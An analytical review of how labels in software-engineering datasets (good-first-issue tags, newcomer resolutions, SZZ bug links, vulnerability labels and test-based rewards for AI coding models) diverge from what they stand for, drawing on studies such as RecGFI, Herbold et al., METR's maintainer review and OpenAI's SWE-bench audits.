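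They then counted each resolver's commits to the project before that fix. With $k=0$, only people with no earlier commits count as newcomers, and 5,448 issues (10.2%) have a positive label. With $k=4$, the number rises to 8,702 (16.3%). Xiao and colleagues leave the choice of $k$ to each project, because one accepted commit may show considerable skill in the Linux kernel but very little in other projects.

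The page for an old issue may include a newcomer's offer to fix it and the discussion of the fix. A model trained on that page could rely on text that reveals the answer, and would then do badly on new issues, which have no such text yet. To avoid this problem, known as leakage, Xiao and colleagues next restored each issue to how it looked when the reporter opened it and how it looked just before anyone began work on it. They dated the start of work by the first pull request that mentioned the issue or the first time a maintainer assigned it to someone. If neither had happened, they used the moment before the issue closed.

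RecGFI's inputs include the issue's text and tags, the reporter's past contributions and project statistics. For the later moment, they also include comments, status changes and the experience of the people involved. The model is an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Because so few labels are positive, the researchers resampled the training data until the two classes were equally large.

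They tested the model in three ways. The ranges in the table cover values of $k$ from 0 to 4.

| Issues held out for testing | AUC when the reporter opens the issue | AUC just before work begins |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth, in rotation | 0.791 to 0.801 | 0.844 to 0.853 |
| The latest tenth | 0.779 to 0.790 | 0.814 to 0.823 |
| All issues from ten projects, in rotation | 0.672 to 0.689 | 0.777 to 0.789 |

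The drop on unseen projects suggests that RecGFI learns a lot about particular projects. With $k=0$ and a newly opened issue, the project's statistics alone gave an AUC of 0.756, while the title and description alone gave 0.619. Newcomers resolve many issues in some projects and hardly any in others, so a judge can score well just by telling the projects apart. This doesn't help a newcomer who has already picked a project, because the project's statistics are the same for every issue on the list. Without the project statistics, the AUC was 0.739.

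The reporter's record was the next most informative input, with an AUC of 0.717 on its own. One reason may be that many newcomers fix bugs they reported themselves. Newcomers reported 23,823 of the issues, and in 2,085 of these the reporter also wrote the fix. Some of those reporters may have made other commits between the report and the fix, so up to 38% of RecGFI's 5,448 positive labels could come from newcomers who fixed their own issue. A fix by someone who ran into the bug and already knew how to repair it is weak evidence that a stranger could fix it from the written report.

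### Tags and resolutions on the same issues

Xiao and colleagues also counted how many tagged issues newcomers had resolved, using $k=0$. Subtracting their counts from the totals gives the full comparison.

| | A newcomer resolved it | Someone else resolved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged for newcomers | 1,376 | 5,106 | 6,482 |
| Not tagged | 4,072 | 42,956 | 47,028 |
| Total | 5,448 | 48,062 | 53,510 |

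Newcomers resolved 21.2% of the tagged issues, 8.7% of the untagged ones and 10.2% overall. The tag is informative, since a tagged issue was about two and a half times as likely as an untagged one to be resolved by a newcomer. But maintainers had tagged only 1,376 (about 25%) of the 5,448 issues that newcomers resolved, so a recommender that showed newcomers only tagged issues would have left out the rest.

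We can also treat the tag itself as a judge. It picks out 25.3% of the issues that newcomers resolved and 10.6% of the others. For a judge that only answers yes or no, the AUC is half of one plus the difference between these rates:

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0.253-0.106)\approx 0.57$$

Under the Oracle Test from the first section, a model that predicted every tag perfectly and used no other information would have an AUC of 0.57 for predicting whether a newcomer resolved the issue. RecGFI reached 0.845 with the same definition of a newcomer. A real model trained on tags could do better than 0.57, because it would score untagged issues by how much they resembled tagged ones.

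Newcomers resolved issues with some other tags almost as often. They resolved 20.0% of issues tagged as untriaged (no maintainer had sorted them yet), 19.7% of documentation issues and 18.9% of those tagged as medium difficulty. The "untriaged" tag isn't meant to recommend an issue to beginners. Projects with many newcomers may use more of these tags, in which case part of the 21.2% also reflects the project rather than the maintainer's judgement of the issue. Newcomers resolved only 3.0% of issues tagged as difficult or important.

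These counts show how often the two labels disagree, but not which one is wrong. Experienced developers may have fixed many suitable issues before a newcomer got to them, and the tag draws newcomers to tagged issues. The data also leave out unresolved issues. The tag appears on 12% of the issues in this set, compared with 1.9% of all issues in the same projects, so the set is far from a random sample.

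The choice of label can change what a team concludes about good issues. Huang and colleagues found that tagged issues tended to have shorter descriptions than untagged ones. Xiao and colleagues found that issues resolved by newcomers had longer descriptions, with a median of 72 words compared with 59 for the rest. Both teams found more code snippets in the issues with a positive label, but a maintainer would draw opposite conclusions from their results about how long a description should be. The contrast may not be due to the label, because the projects differ and the difference in Huang's data is very small.

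Earlier research found a much higher success rate for tagged issues, although Xiao and colleagues report it inconsistently. *A First Look at Good First Issues on GitHub* (Tan, Zhou and Sun, 2020) examined 9,368 tagged issues from 816 popular projects. In their main text, Xiao and colleagues cite 40.9% from this study as the share of tagged issues that newcomers did not solve. In a footnote, they treat 40.9% as the share that newcomers did solve, compare it with their own 21.2%, and attribute the difference to the earlier study's broader definition of a newcomer, which allows two previous commits.

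The main text is almost certainly right. Tan, Zhou and Sun write in their abstract that "almost half of GFIs are not solved by newcomers" (GFI stands for good first issue), which fits 40.9% better than the 59.1% implied by the footnote. Newcomers therefore solved about 59% of the tagged issues in the 2020 study, compared with 21% in RecGFI's data. The definition of a newcomer probably explains only part of this gap. Raising $k$ from 0 to 2 in RecGFI's data adds 37% to the number of issues that newcomers resolved, though the increase could be larger among tagged issues alone. The two studies also sampled different projects.

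### The field trial

Xiao and colleagues also tried RecGFI on live projects. On 23 August 2021, they collected 3,130 open issues that had seen activity in the past week and kept the 511 that RecGFI scored above 0.7. Many of these were not ready to recommend, including 115 that someone was already working on and 70 that needed more information. Subtracting all the exclusions they report leaves 292 issues, but they continue with 216 and do not explain the difference.

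Of these 216 issues, 67 already had a tag for newcomers, and the researchers judged another 28 unsuitable from what people had written on the page. They suggested 60 of the remaining 121 to the maintainers, limiting the number per project to avoid looking like spammers. The maintainers replied about 33, accepting 16 as good first issues and refusing 17.

The paper turns these numbers into a precision (the share of recommendations that were correct) of 64.84%:

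$$\frac{16+67}{16+17+67+28}=\frac{83}{128}$$

This calculation treats the maintainers' verdicts as correct, except on the 28 issues that the researchers rejected themselves. Xiao and colleagues trained RecGFI on resolutions because they considered manual tags scarce and sometimes inappropriate, but here they use manual tags to measure whether it works. The 67 tagged issues also make up most of the successes, and the presence of a tag is one of RecGFI's inputs. Maintainers accepted 16 of the 33 untagged issues they replied about, or 48%.

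By January 2022, developers had resolved five of the 16 accepted issues and eight of the 17 refused ones. Newcomers wrote the fixes for three of the accepted issues and two of the refused ones. (The abstract's "five have been resolved by a newcomer" combines both groups.) The fixes for the two refused issues each changed only several lines, and Xiao and colleagues take these two issues as preliminary evidence that maintainers are not always right.

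The sample is too small to show whether the verdicts predicted which issues newcomers would fix. If the five fixes by newcomers were distributed at random among the 13 resolved issues, at least three would be in the accepted group about one time in four. The maintainers also tagged the issues they accepted, which made those issues more visible to newcomers. A refusal does not necessarily mean that the maintainer thought the issue was too hard. A maintainer using Oppia's or JabRef's criteria could reasonably refuse an issue that a newcomer then fixes in an afternoon.

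### Searching by tag and searching by past resolutions

The most direct way to measure the effect of the label would be to train the same model twice on the same issues, once with tags and once with resolutions, and test both versions on later issues. Xiao and colleagues did not do this for RecGFI, although their data include both labels. Separate studies have trained Stanik's text-based method on each label. Huang and colleagues used tags, with the method as a baseline, and Xiao and colleagues used resolutions, where it had an AUC of 0.604. But the two studies used different projects, and each tested the method only against the label it was trained on, so their results do not isolate the effect of the label.

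The nearest later comparison is in the 2023 paper by Xiao, Li and colleagues. It includes GFI-Bot, which He, Su and colleagues (2022), in *GFI-Bot*, built on RecGFI's approach to find and tag issues on a project's behalf. (If projects adopt such bots, their tags will no longer be purely a record of what maintainers think.)

To test the recommenders, Xiao, Li and colleagues reconstructed each newcomer's choice of issue. They took the first issue the newcomer had resolved in a project and listed it with the other issues open at the time. After dropping lists with fewer than ten issues, they had 11,615 lists with a median length of 32 issues. A recommender did well if it ranked the issue the newcomer had resolved near the top of the list.

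They compared GFI-Bot with a newcomer who goes through the tagged issues first, in random order, and then the untagged ones. They also tested their own system, PFIRec, which also learns from resolutions but considers each newcomer's past work. The table gives medians over 18 test periods.

| Order in which the newcomer checks issues | Right issue in first place | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | Position of the right issue |
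|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged issues first, otherwise random | 6% | 22% | 42% | 13th |
| GFI-Bot | 7% | 31% | 52% | 10th |
| PFIRec | 15% | 42% | 61% | 7th |

Checking the tagged issues first was only slightly better than a random order. Xiao, Li and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of tags, since a newcomer gets little guidance from them in a project with two tagged issues and thirty untagged ones. GFI-Bot did better, though its advantage was very small for the first issue in the ranking. This is some evidence for learning from resolutions, but it compares a trained model with raw tags, and a model trained on tags would also rank the untagged issues. The test also favours GFI-Bot because it scores every method by the kind of label that GFI-Bot was trained on.

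Xiao, Li and colleagues left Huang's tag-trained model, the obvious competitor, out of their comparison. They said it needs information about the files changed in the fix, which nobody has in advance. But Huang and colleagues had dropped those features from their prediction model for the same reason, so a comparison should have been possible.

PFIRec put the right issue first twice as often as GFI-Bot by predicting which issue suits a particular person, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the choice of prediction target. In the same data, 238 newcomers had commented on or otherwise engaged with 199 tagged issues that newcomers eventually resolved. Only 14 of the 238 resolved the issue they had shown interest in, and other newcomers fixed the rest. In one case from the code editor VS Code, a newcomer's attempt failed after 26 days because they did not know a grammar format the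 fix required. Another newcomer resolved the issue four days later. The issue suited one newcomer but not the other, and a single yes-or-no label cannot record that difference, whether it comes from a tag or from a resolution.

The test also counts a recommendation as correct only if it is the issue the newcomer resolved, although a list of 32 issues may contain several others that the same person could have resolved. The percentages in the table are therefore better for comparing recommenders than for judging how often a recommendation would be useful.

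### Recent changes in what happens to newcomers' fixes

Labels based on resolutions also depend on when the researchers collected them. The *Longitudinal Analysis* followed 37 of GitHub's most popular software projects from July 2021 to June 2025. Newcomers, defined as people making their first pull request to a project, opened pull requests for 891 of the 3,300 tagged issues (27%), and the yearly figure stayed between 25% and 29%.

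The 27% includes failed attempts, and the 3,300 issues include those that nobody resolved, so the figure is not directly comparable with RecGFI's 21%, the share of resolved issues that newcomers fixed. Newcomers made 1,117 pull requests for tagged issues, and maintainers merged 53% of them, or about 592. Even if every merged pull request resolved a separate issue, newcomers would have resolved about 18% of the tagged issues.

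Maintainers merged 61.9% of these pull requests in the year to June 2023 but only 42.2% in the year to June 2025. Descriptions grew 57% longer over the four years, mostly around the time ChatGPT came into wide use, but neither the length of the description nor the size of the change distinguished merged pull requests from the others. The researchers suggest, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that an influx of low-quality or AI-generated contributions may have made maintainers less willing to tag issues. Such an influx could also explain part of the lower merge rate, but the researchers did not measure how many contributions came from AI tools.

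The unevenness of the decline may be more of a problem for a recommender than the average decline. In the year to June 2023, maintainers merged 83.5% of newcomers' bug fixes for tagged issues and 54.8% of their new features. Two years later, they merged 45.9% of the bug fixes and 55.6% of the features. That last year had only 53 bug fixes and 35 features, so the higher rate for features may be due to chance, but the large advantage of bug fixes had gone. A recommender trained on the earlier merges would still recommend bug fixes to newcomers first.

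## Bug tags, defect links and vulnerability labels in software data

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *A Bug or a Suggestion?*, collected almost 1.3 million labelled issues and found the tag "bug", or an equivalent, on 51.6% of them. Researchers use this tag to train defect predictors, which score the files or changes in a project by how likely they are to contain a bug, so that developers know where to test most carefully. The predictors are meant to find faults in particular pieces of code, but projects do not keep complete lists of their faults, so researchers reconstruct the list from the tags and the history of the code.

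### From a bug report to a label on the code

Most public defect datasets rely on an algorithm called SZZ, after the initials of its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, they used it to find changes in Mozilla and Eclipse that later needed fixing. Suppose issue 212, tagged "bug", reports that a library crashes on an empty file. SZZ works as follows.

1. It searches the messages that developers write with their commits for numbers, and looks up the issue with each number. A commit with the message "Fix #212" is therefore a candidate. The algorithm checks whether anyone has marked the issue as fixed, whether the commit's author is the person assigned to the issue, whether the message contains the issue's title or description, and whether the commit changes a file attached to the issue. Two matches are enough to count the commit as a bug fix. One is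 enough if the message also contains a word such as "fix" or clearly refers to an issue number.
2. For every line that the fix changed or deleted, it finds the last earlier commit that touched the line.
3. If that earlier commit came before the bug report, it counts as the one that introduced the bug. If it came later, users had already seen the crash, so the algorithm keeps it only if it was itself a bug fix (perhaps an incomplete one) or introduced some other bug.

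Change-level datasets label the commits found in this way. Release-level datasets label files instead and generally skip the tracing. They count a file as defective in a release if developers changed it to fix a bug reported in the six months after the release. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, found no empirical basis for the six-month limit.

Each step replaces the fault with something easier to look up.

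| What the record shows | What it stands in for | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Someone filed the issue as a bug | The code was faulty | The reporter wanted a new feature |
| A commit message contains the issue's number | The commit repaired the fault | The number refers to something else |
| The fix changed these lines | These lines were faulty | The developer also tidied up some comments |
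| A commit was the last to touch the line | That commit introduced the fault | It only changed the indentation |
| The report came within six months of a release | The release contained the fault | A later change introduced it |

Some of these failures are common. Mills and others, as summarised by Herbold and colleagues, checked the file changes in bug-fixing commits by hand and found that about 64% had nothing to do with the fix. Nearly half of these only added code, which SZZ ignores because a new line has no earlier version to trace. Most of the others changed tests, comments or the arrangement of the code. In another manual check of 86 bugs in two projects, only 24% of the commits that SZZ identified as introducing a bug had done so. That check counted only the earliest responsible commit as correct, so it may understate SZZ's accuracy.

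### Hand checks of the "bug" tag

Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked the accuracy of issue tags by reading 7,401 issues that the developers of five Java projects had marked as fixed. They counted an issue as a bug if resolving it meant correcting what the code did. One researcher classified every issue. Another then reclassified the 3,093 that seemed to have the wrong tag, without seeing the first researcher's classifications. The two disagreed about 340 issues and settled those together.

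Of the issues filed as bugs, 33.8% were not bugs. Improvements to working code made up 9.0% of the total, documentation 5.1% and new features 3.9%, and most of the rest were tasks such as clean-ups or changes to tests. In one case, a user reported that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting, and the developers resolved the issue by correcting the setting's spelling in the documentation.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that issues are mistagged mainly because the reporter chooses the tag. The reporter does this before anyone has diagnosed the problem, and many issue trackers select "bug" by default. The developer who finds the cause would be a better judge but rarely has a reason to change the tag.

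The wrong tags caused files to be mislabeled. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a real bug, ranging from 21% in Tomcat to 70% in HTTPClient. The opposite error was common only in Tomcat, where 38% of the files with no bug on record had in fact had one. In the other four projects, the figure was 1% or less.

The 2019 study by Herbold and colleagues repeated the check on 38 projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Two researchers independently read all 11,295 issues that had both a "bug" tag and a linked commit, and a panel settled their disagreements. In the median project, 42.3% of the tags were wrong, and even in the best project about a fifth were. The researchers also read 1,833 issues with other tags, of which an average of only 1.3% were bugs.

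Both teams kept the original tag when they were unsure, so the true error rates, by their definitions, may be higher than reported. But a maintainer might reject those definitions. Herbold and colleagues acknowledge that developers may use "bug" for anything undesirable, including a missing page of documentation. A tag used this way is good for planning work but is a poor label for locating faulty code.

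### What one-sided errors do to a classifier

Herbold and colleagues confirmed 6,367 of the 11,295 issues tagged as bugs, so 4,928 tags were wrong. The same projects had 11,980 linked issues with other tags. If 1.3% of those were bugs, about 156 bugs lacked the tag, or one for every 30 or so wrong "bug" tags. A real bug then had a 98% chance of getting the tag, and a non-bug had a 29% chance.

Write $p(x)$ for the true chance that an issue with features $x$ is a bug. If every non-bug ran the same risk of a wrong tag, then

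$$P(\text{tag}\mid x)=0.98\,p(x)+0.29\,(1-p(x))=0.29+0.69\,p(x)$$

A classifier that has learned the tags perfectly will label an issue a bug when this value is above 0.5, which happens once the true chance is above about 0.3. It will catch nearly all the bugs, but it will also flag many issues that are probably not bugs. Raising the cut-off to about 0.64 would fix this, unless reporters mistag some kinds of non-bug, such as complaints about slow performance, more often than others. In that case the ranking can be wrong, as it was for the terse and detailed issues, and changing the cut-off will not correct it.

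In *On the Feasibility of Automated Prediction of Bug and Non-Bug Issues*, Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2020) trained the same kind of text classifier on raw tags and on hand-checked labels, then tested both on hand-checked issues. Recall is the share of real bugs that the classifier finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Training labels | Recall | Precision | Mean F1 |
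|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tags | Nearly always above 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Hand-checked labels | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.65 to 1.0 | 0.65 |

This pattern matches the arithmetic. The wrong tags produced a very different classifier, but anyone who compared only the F1 scores would conclude that they did no harm. Some of the difference may be due to the amount of data, because there were many more raw tags than checked labels. The researchers think more checked data might close the gap in recall but probably not the gap in precision.

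They also ran a more realistic test, in which they trained the classifier on older issues, mostly with raw tags, and used it to classify newer ones. It found over 90% of the bugs, but only about 55% of the issues it labeled as bugs were bugs. The existing tags were about five percentage points better. A project that used this classifier to tag its issues would get roughly the tags it already has.

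The classifier can still help clean up old data. When Herbold and colleagues used the tags to identify bug-fixing commits, they got 81 false fixes for every 100 real ones. Using the classifier's labels instead reduced the false fixes to 47 but missed about nine of the real ones. This may be because part of the error in the tags is random, so the classifier can correct a tag that does not fit the text. It will still reproduce mistakes that reporters make consistently.

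Zhu and colleagues' automatic correction has the same limitation. For each issue, their program found the 20 issues with the most similar titles and reversed its tag if at least 16 of them had the opposite one. If most reporters file a certain kind of request as a bug, this procedure will change the few correct tags to match. They also ran their test labels through the corrector, so their F1 of 0.856 partly measures how well the classifier agrees with the corrector.

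### Which fixes get linked

SZZ can use a correct tag only if it can connect the issue to a commit. To measure how often it does, Herbold and colleagues collected 18,721 correct links between commits and issues tagged as bugs, checking the ambiguous ones by hand. SZZ found 85.4% of the correct links in the median project, and added wrong links equal to 12.3% of the number of correct links.

SZZ did far worse on some projects because of how their developers worked. In Commons Collections, a Java library, it found only 18.8% of the links because developers often fixed issues without assigning them to anyone, so the check that compares the commit's author with the assigned person failed. In Parquet, developers wrote GitHub pull request numbers in their commit messages, and SZZ looked these up in a different tracker, so it produced more than four wrong links for every correct one.

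These errors are systematic because they depend on a project's habits, not on the quality of its code. In a dataset that pools several projects, code from projects that keep careful records will appear to have more bugs. The same could happen within a project if the maintainers of one component cite issue numbers and those of another do not. Herzig and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that several open-source datasets were systematically biased and that the bias affected defect predictors.

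Developers on the Apache projects are known for citing issue numbers carefully. Even so, 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen commits without a recognised link referred to an older issue tracker whose records no longer exist. No linking method can find bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so the files that contain them count as clean.

Better linking solves only part of the problem. Herbold and colleagues built an improved version of SZZ that recognises the tracker's full issue codes and ignores changes to comments, tests and layout. It found almost all of the commits that their best labels identified as introducing a bug. But it also wrongly flagged 70 commits for every 100 it flagged correctly, mostly because it still relied on the "bug" tags.

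The errors accumulate in release-level data. In the median release, SZZ and the six-month window correctly labeled only a third of the defective files, and slightly more than half of the files they marked as defective were clean. These figures are measured against the researchers' own method, which traces each bug to the changes that introduced it. In a test on 20 bugs whose cause a developer had named in a commit message, this method assigned all 20 to the right releases, while the six-month window was right for 12. Developers had fixed half of these bugs within about five days, so they are probably easier to trace than most.

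### The dispute over whether wrong labels harm prediction

Researchers disagree about how much these labeling errors matter for defect predictors. Kim and others found that predictors became considerably less accurate when 20% to 35% of the training labels were wrong. Herzig and colleagues ranked the files in each project by their number of bugs, before and after correcting the tags, and found that 16% to 40% of the files in the top tenth did not belong there. But they did not train a predictor, so a model trained on the wrong tags might still learn to find the files with the most bugs.

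Tantithamthavorn and others (2015) is the usual reference for the opposite view, but later papers describe its result in different ways. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles, 2021) cites it as finding that mislabelled issues have little impact, while Herbold and colleagues cite it as a warning. Both descriptions have a basis in the findings, because noisy labels rarely affected precision but typically reduced recall by 32% to 44%. Mislabelling therefore matters more to a team that wants to find most of the bugs than to one that wants few false alarms.

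Herbold and colleagues separated the effects of wrong training labels from those of wrong test labels. Using 203 releases, they trained one type of predictor on SZZ labels and on their own cleaned labels, and measured whether it could save money. A predictor is worth using only if a missed bug costs enough to justify checking the files it flags, but not so much that it would be cheaper to check everything. For some releases, no cost per missed bug meets both conditions.

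| Training labels | Test labels | Releases where the predictor could never save money |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 42.4% |
| SZZ | Cleaned | 46.3% |
| SZZ | SZZ | 72.4% |

Changing the training labels made no statistically significant difference to the cost limits, although a later passage in the paper says that it did. Changing the test labels had a small but significant effect, and made the same predictor look much less useful. Wrong test labels lowered the predictor's measured performance here, whereas in the earlier example of terse and detailed issues they favoured the judge that had learned them. The difference may be because many SZZ errors follow no pattern that a model could learn.

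This is only weak evidence that wrong training labels are harmless. Even with cleaned labels, the predictor could not pay for itself in two fifths of the releases. Cleaner labels may not visibly improve a model that has learned little about where the bugs are.

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues studied predictors that score each change as a developer submits it. They reread 1,880 supposed bugs from OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, that McIntosh and Kamei had used in an earlier study. Of these, 548 (29.1%) were not bugs. Another 212 (11.3%) were "extrinsic" bugs, which came from outside the project's code, for example from a change in an external library. No commit in OpenStack had introduced these bugs, but SZZ had attributed each of them to a commit.

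Adding the mislabelled issues to the 1,120 remaining bugs changed the model's AUC by −4 to +3 points, depending on the period. Adding the extrinsic bugs instead lowered it by up to 3 points in some periods and raised it in others. The paper reports a larger gain, of up to 16 points, from removing only the extrinsic bugs from the original data. That is hard to reconcile with another of its comparisons, in which a model using the original data scored up to 15 points higher than one using the fully cleaned data. The researchers attribute the higher score to overfitting.

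They also tested each model on later periods of the same version of the dataset, so removing the bad labels changed both the training data and the test data. A higher AUC could mean that the model had improved or that the test had become easier. Herbold and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same cleaned labels to test models that had been trained differently.

The OpenStack data show more clearly what the models learn. The commits that SZZ wrongly blamed differed from those that had introduced real bugs in most of the properties the model used, including size and developer experience, so the errors were not random with respect to the inputs. After the researchers removed the extrinsic bugs, the size of a change accounted for 20% to 49% of the short-period models' explanatory power, compared with 3% to 37% before. The highest share for code-review activity in any period fell from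 59% to 26%. A manager who used the original model to decide whether to encourage smaller changes or better reviews could have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if the model's predictions were reasonably accurate.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Files that developers change often tend to have both more bugs and more new features, so a model trained on a mixture of the two can still find many of the bugs. Herzig and colleagues warn that such a model would "predict changes, not defects". This matters most for files that change often but work correctly, or that rarely change but contain bugs, and an average score over all files can easily hide the model's errors on them.

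Checking the test labels by hand is worthwhile on either view. Herbold and colleagues estimate that their check took two to three minutes per issue, so 1,000 issues would take about 50 hours at most. Almost all the errors are issues wrongly tagged as bugs, so a team can concentrate on the issues with that tag.

### Labels for security flaws

People who build datasets for training vulnerability detectors often use a similar method. They collect commits that fixed a known security flaw and label every function those commits changed as vulnerable in its old version and safe in its new one. They also label functions that no security fix has touched as safe.

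A commit that repairs one function and renames a variable in four others will therefore produce five "vulnerable" functions, four of them wrongly labeled. Mills and others found that 64% of the file changes in bug-fixing commits had nothing to do with the fix, which suggests that this could be a serious problem. But they studied files and ordinary bugs, and the rate for functions in security fixes may be different.

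The "safe" labels are also doubtful, since a function with no security fix may be secure or may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Wrong "bug" tags mostly add false positives, but this method can produce many false positives and many false negatives. If a detector correctly flags an undiscovered flaw in the test data, its score goes down.

A stricter test is to give the detector a function from before and after its security fix, when the two versions may differ by a single line. A detector that has only learned which kinds of code tend to need security fixes, such as code that reads data from a network, will score both versions about the same. It could still do well on a test set of unrelated functions, where recognising that kind of code is often enough to predict the label.

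## Passing tests, merged code and software that works

The labels in the previous section came from records of old faults. When an AI model writes the code, developers usually produce the label right away by running a test suite, a set of small programs that call the code and check the results. Kraishan (2026) writes in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that benchmarks such as HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises, made tests the standard measure for code models. Tests cost little, run quickly and need no rater.

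Tests suit training even better than scoring, because reinforcement learning requires a judgment of every attempt the model makes. Most methods for code therefore use a binary reward of 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, according to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how developers turn a merged pull request into such a reward.

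1. They split the merged change into the fix and the tests that came with it, and restore the project to its state before the fix.
2. They check that the tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place.
3. They give the model the issue, run the tests on whatever it writes, and use the result as the reward.

The check in step 2 shows that the tests distinguish the old code from one correct fix. It does not show whether they give the right result for a different fix, or for one that is almost right.

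A code change may first pass its tests, then be merged, and then keep working as part of the software. At each stage, the label can be a false positive or a false negative.

| Link | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Tests stand in for a good change | The change passes, but a maintainer would refuse it | The change fails, although it is correct |
| A merge stands in for working software | The merged change turns out to be faulty | A maintainer refuses a change that would have worked |

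### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

In March 2026, METR published a study of code changes that pass tests but that maintainers would not merge. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 issues that OpenAI's raters had screened. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

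The maintainers worked in a private copy of each project and did not know who or what had written a change. They either accepted it or requested revisions and gave a reason. They could not run the project's automated checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests and asked them to overlook any missing tests.

Maintainers also sometimes reject good changes. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

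After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass. However, the two gaps imply that maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing changes, or 58% after adjustment, so the adjusted shortfall is closer to two fifths than to half. This estimate is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 47 reference changes. The true baseline could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the shortfall between about a quarter and a half. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

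METR sorted the refusals by their main reason:

- *Core functionality*: the change did not resolve the issue, or had bugs.
- *Broken code elsewhere*: the change damaged another part of the project.
- *Code quality*: the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two reasons mean that the tests missed a fault, while the third means that the maintainers wanted something the tests were never meant to measure. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found faults in the core function of more of its passing changes. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

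Small complaints alone do not explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes cleared this bar, but the models still scored only roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

METR does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the models on it.

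### Correct changes that fail the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests. It checked 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. The 31 changes were not a random sample, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much higher rate among the problems that models find hard. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

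| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests for an issue in pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| The tests check for things the issue does not ask for | 18.8% | The original change to sympy fixed three issues, but the model sees the description of only one |
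| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The first two kinds, 54.3% of the audited problems, directly make the tests reject correct work. These shares do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed. Still, 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82 problems, or 16% of all 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier error rate estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

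METR's result and OpenAI's can both be right. A weak model's change may be wrong whether or not the tests are fair. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so flawed tests account for a larger share of their failures. A model that failed all 82 flawed problems and solved everything else would score 84%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

Some models still passed flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning contained the parameter that the tests required, recalled from the project's release notes. OpenAI concluded that the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, so a pass on these problems may be evidence of memorization.

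OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task before a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks were found to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

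Some of these tasks do not reject correct work, because OpenAI's count includes tasks whose tests have low coverage and let incomplete fixes pass. Low coverage was the engineers' most common choice of problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review chose it for 4.1%. Excluding these tasks leaves about 25% of the benchmark by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents'. Most of the remaining tasks have tests that are too strict or descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

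### What a model would learn from each error

According to *The Verification Horizon*, false acceptances in training reinforce wrong behaviour, and false rejections penalise correct behaviour. The strength of these effects depends on the training method. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a common method, GRPO, in its experiments. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

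Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pylint issue. Two are wrong, five are correct but use a different function name, and one is correct and happens to use `get_annotation`. Only the last one passes the tests. Its adjusted reward is about +2.6, and the other seven each get about −0.4. Training therefore discourages the five correct fixes as much as the two wrong ones, and rewards the model for guessing the name. If no attempt had used the right name, all eight rewards would be equal, every adjusted reward would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the issue.

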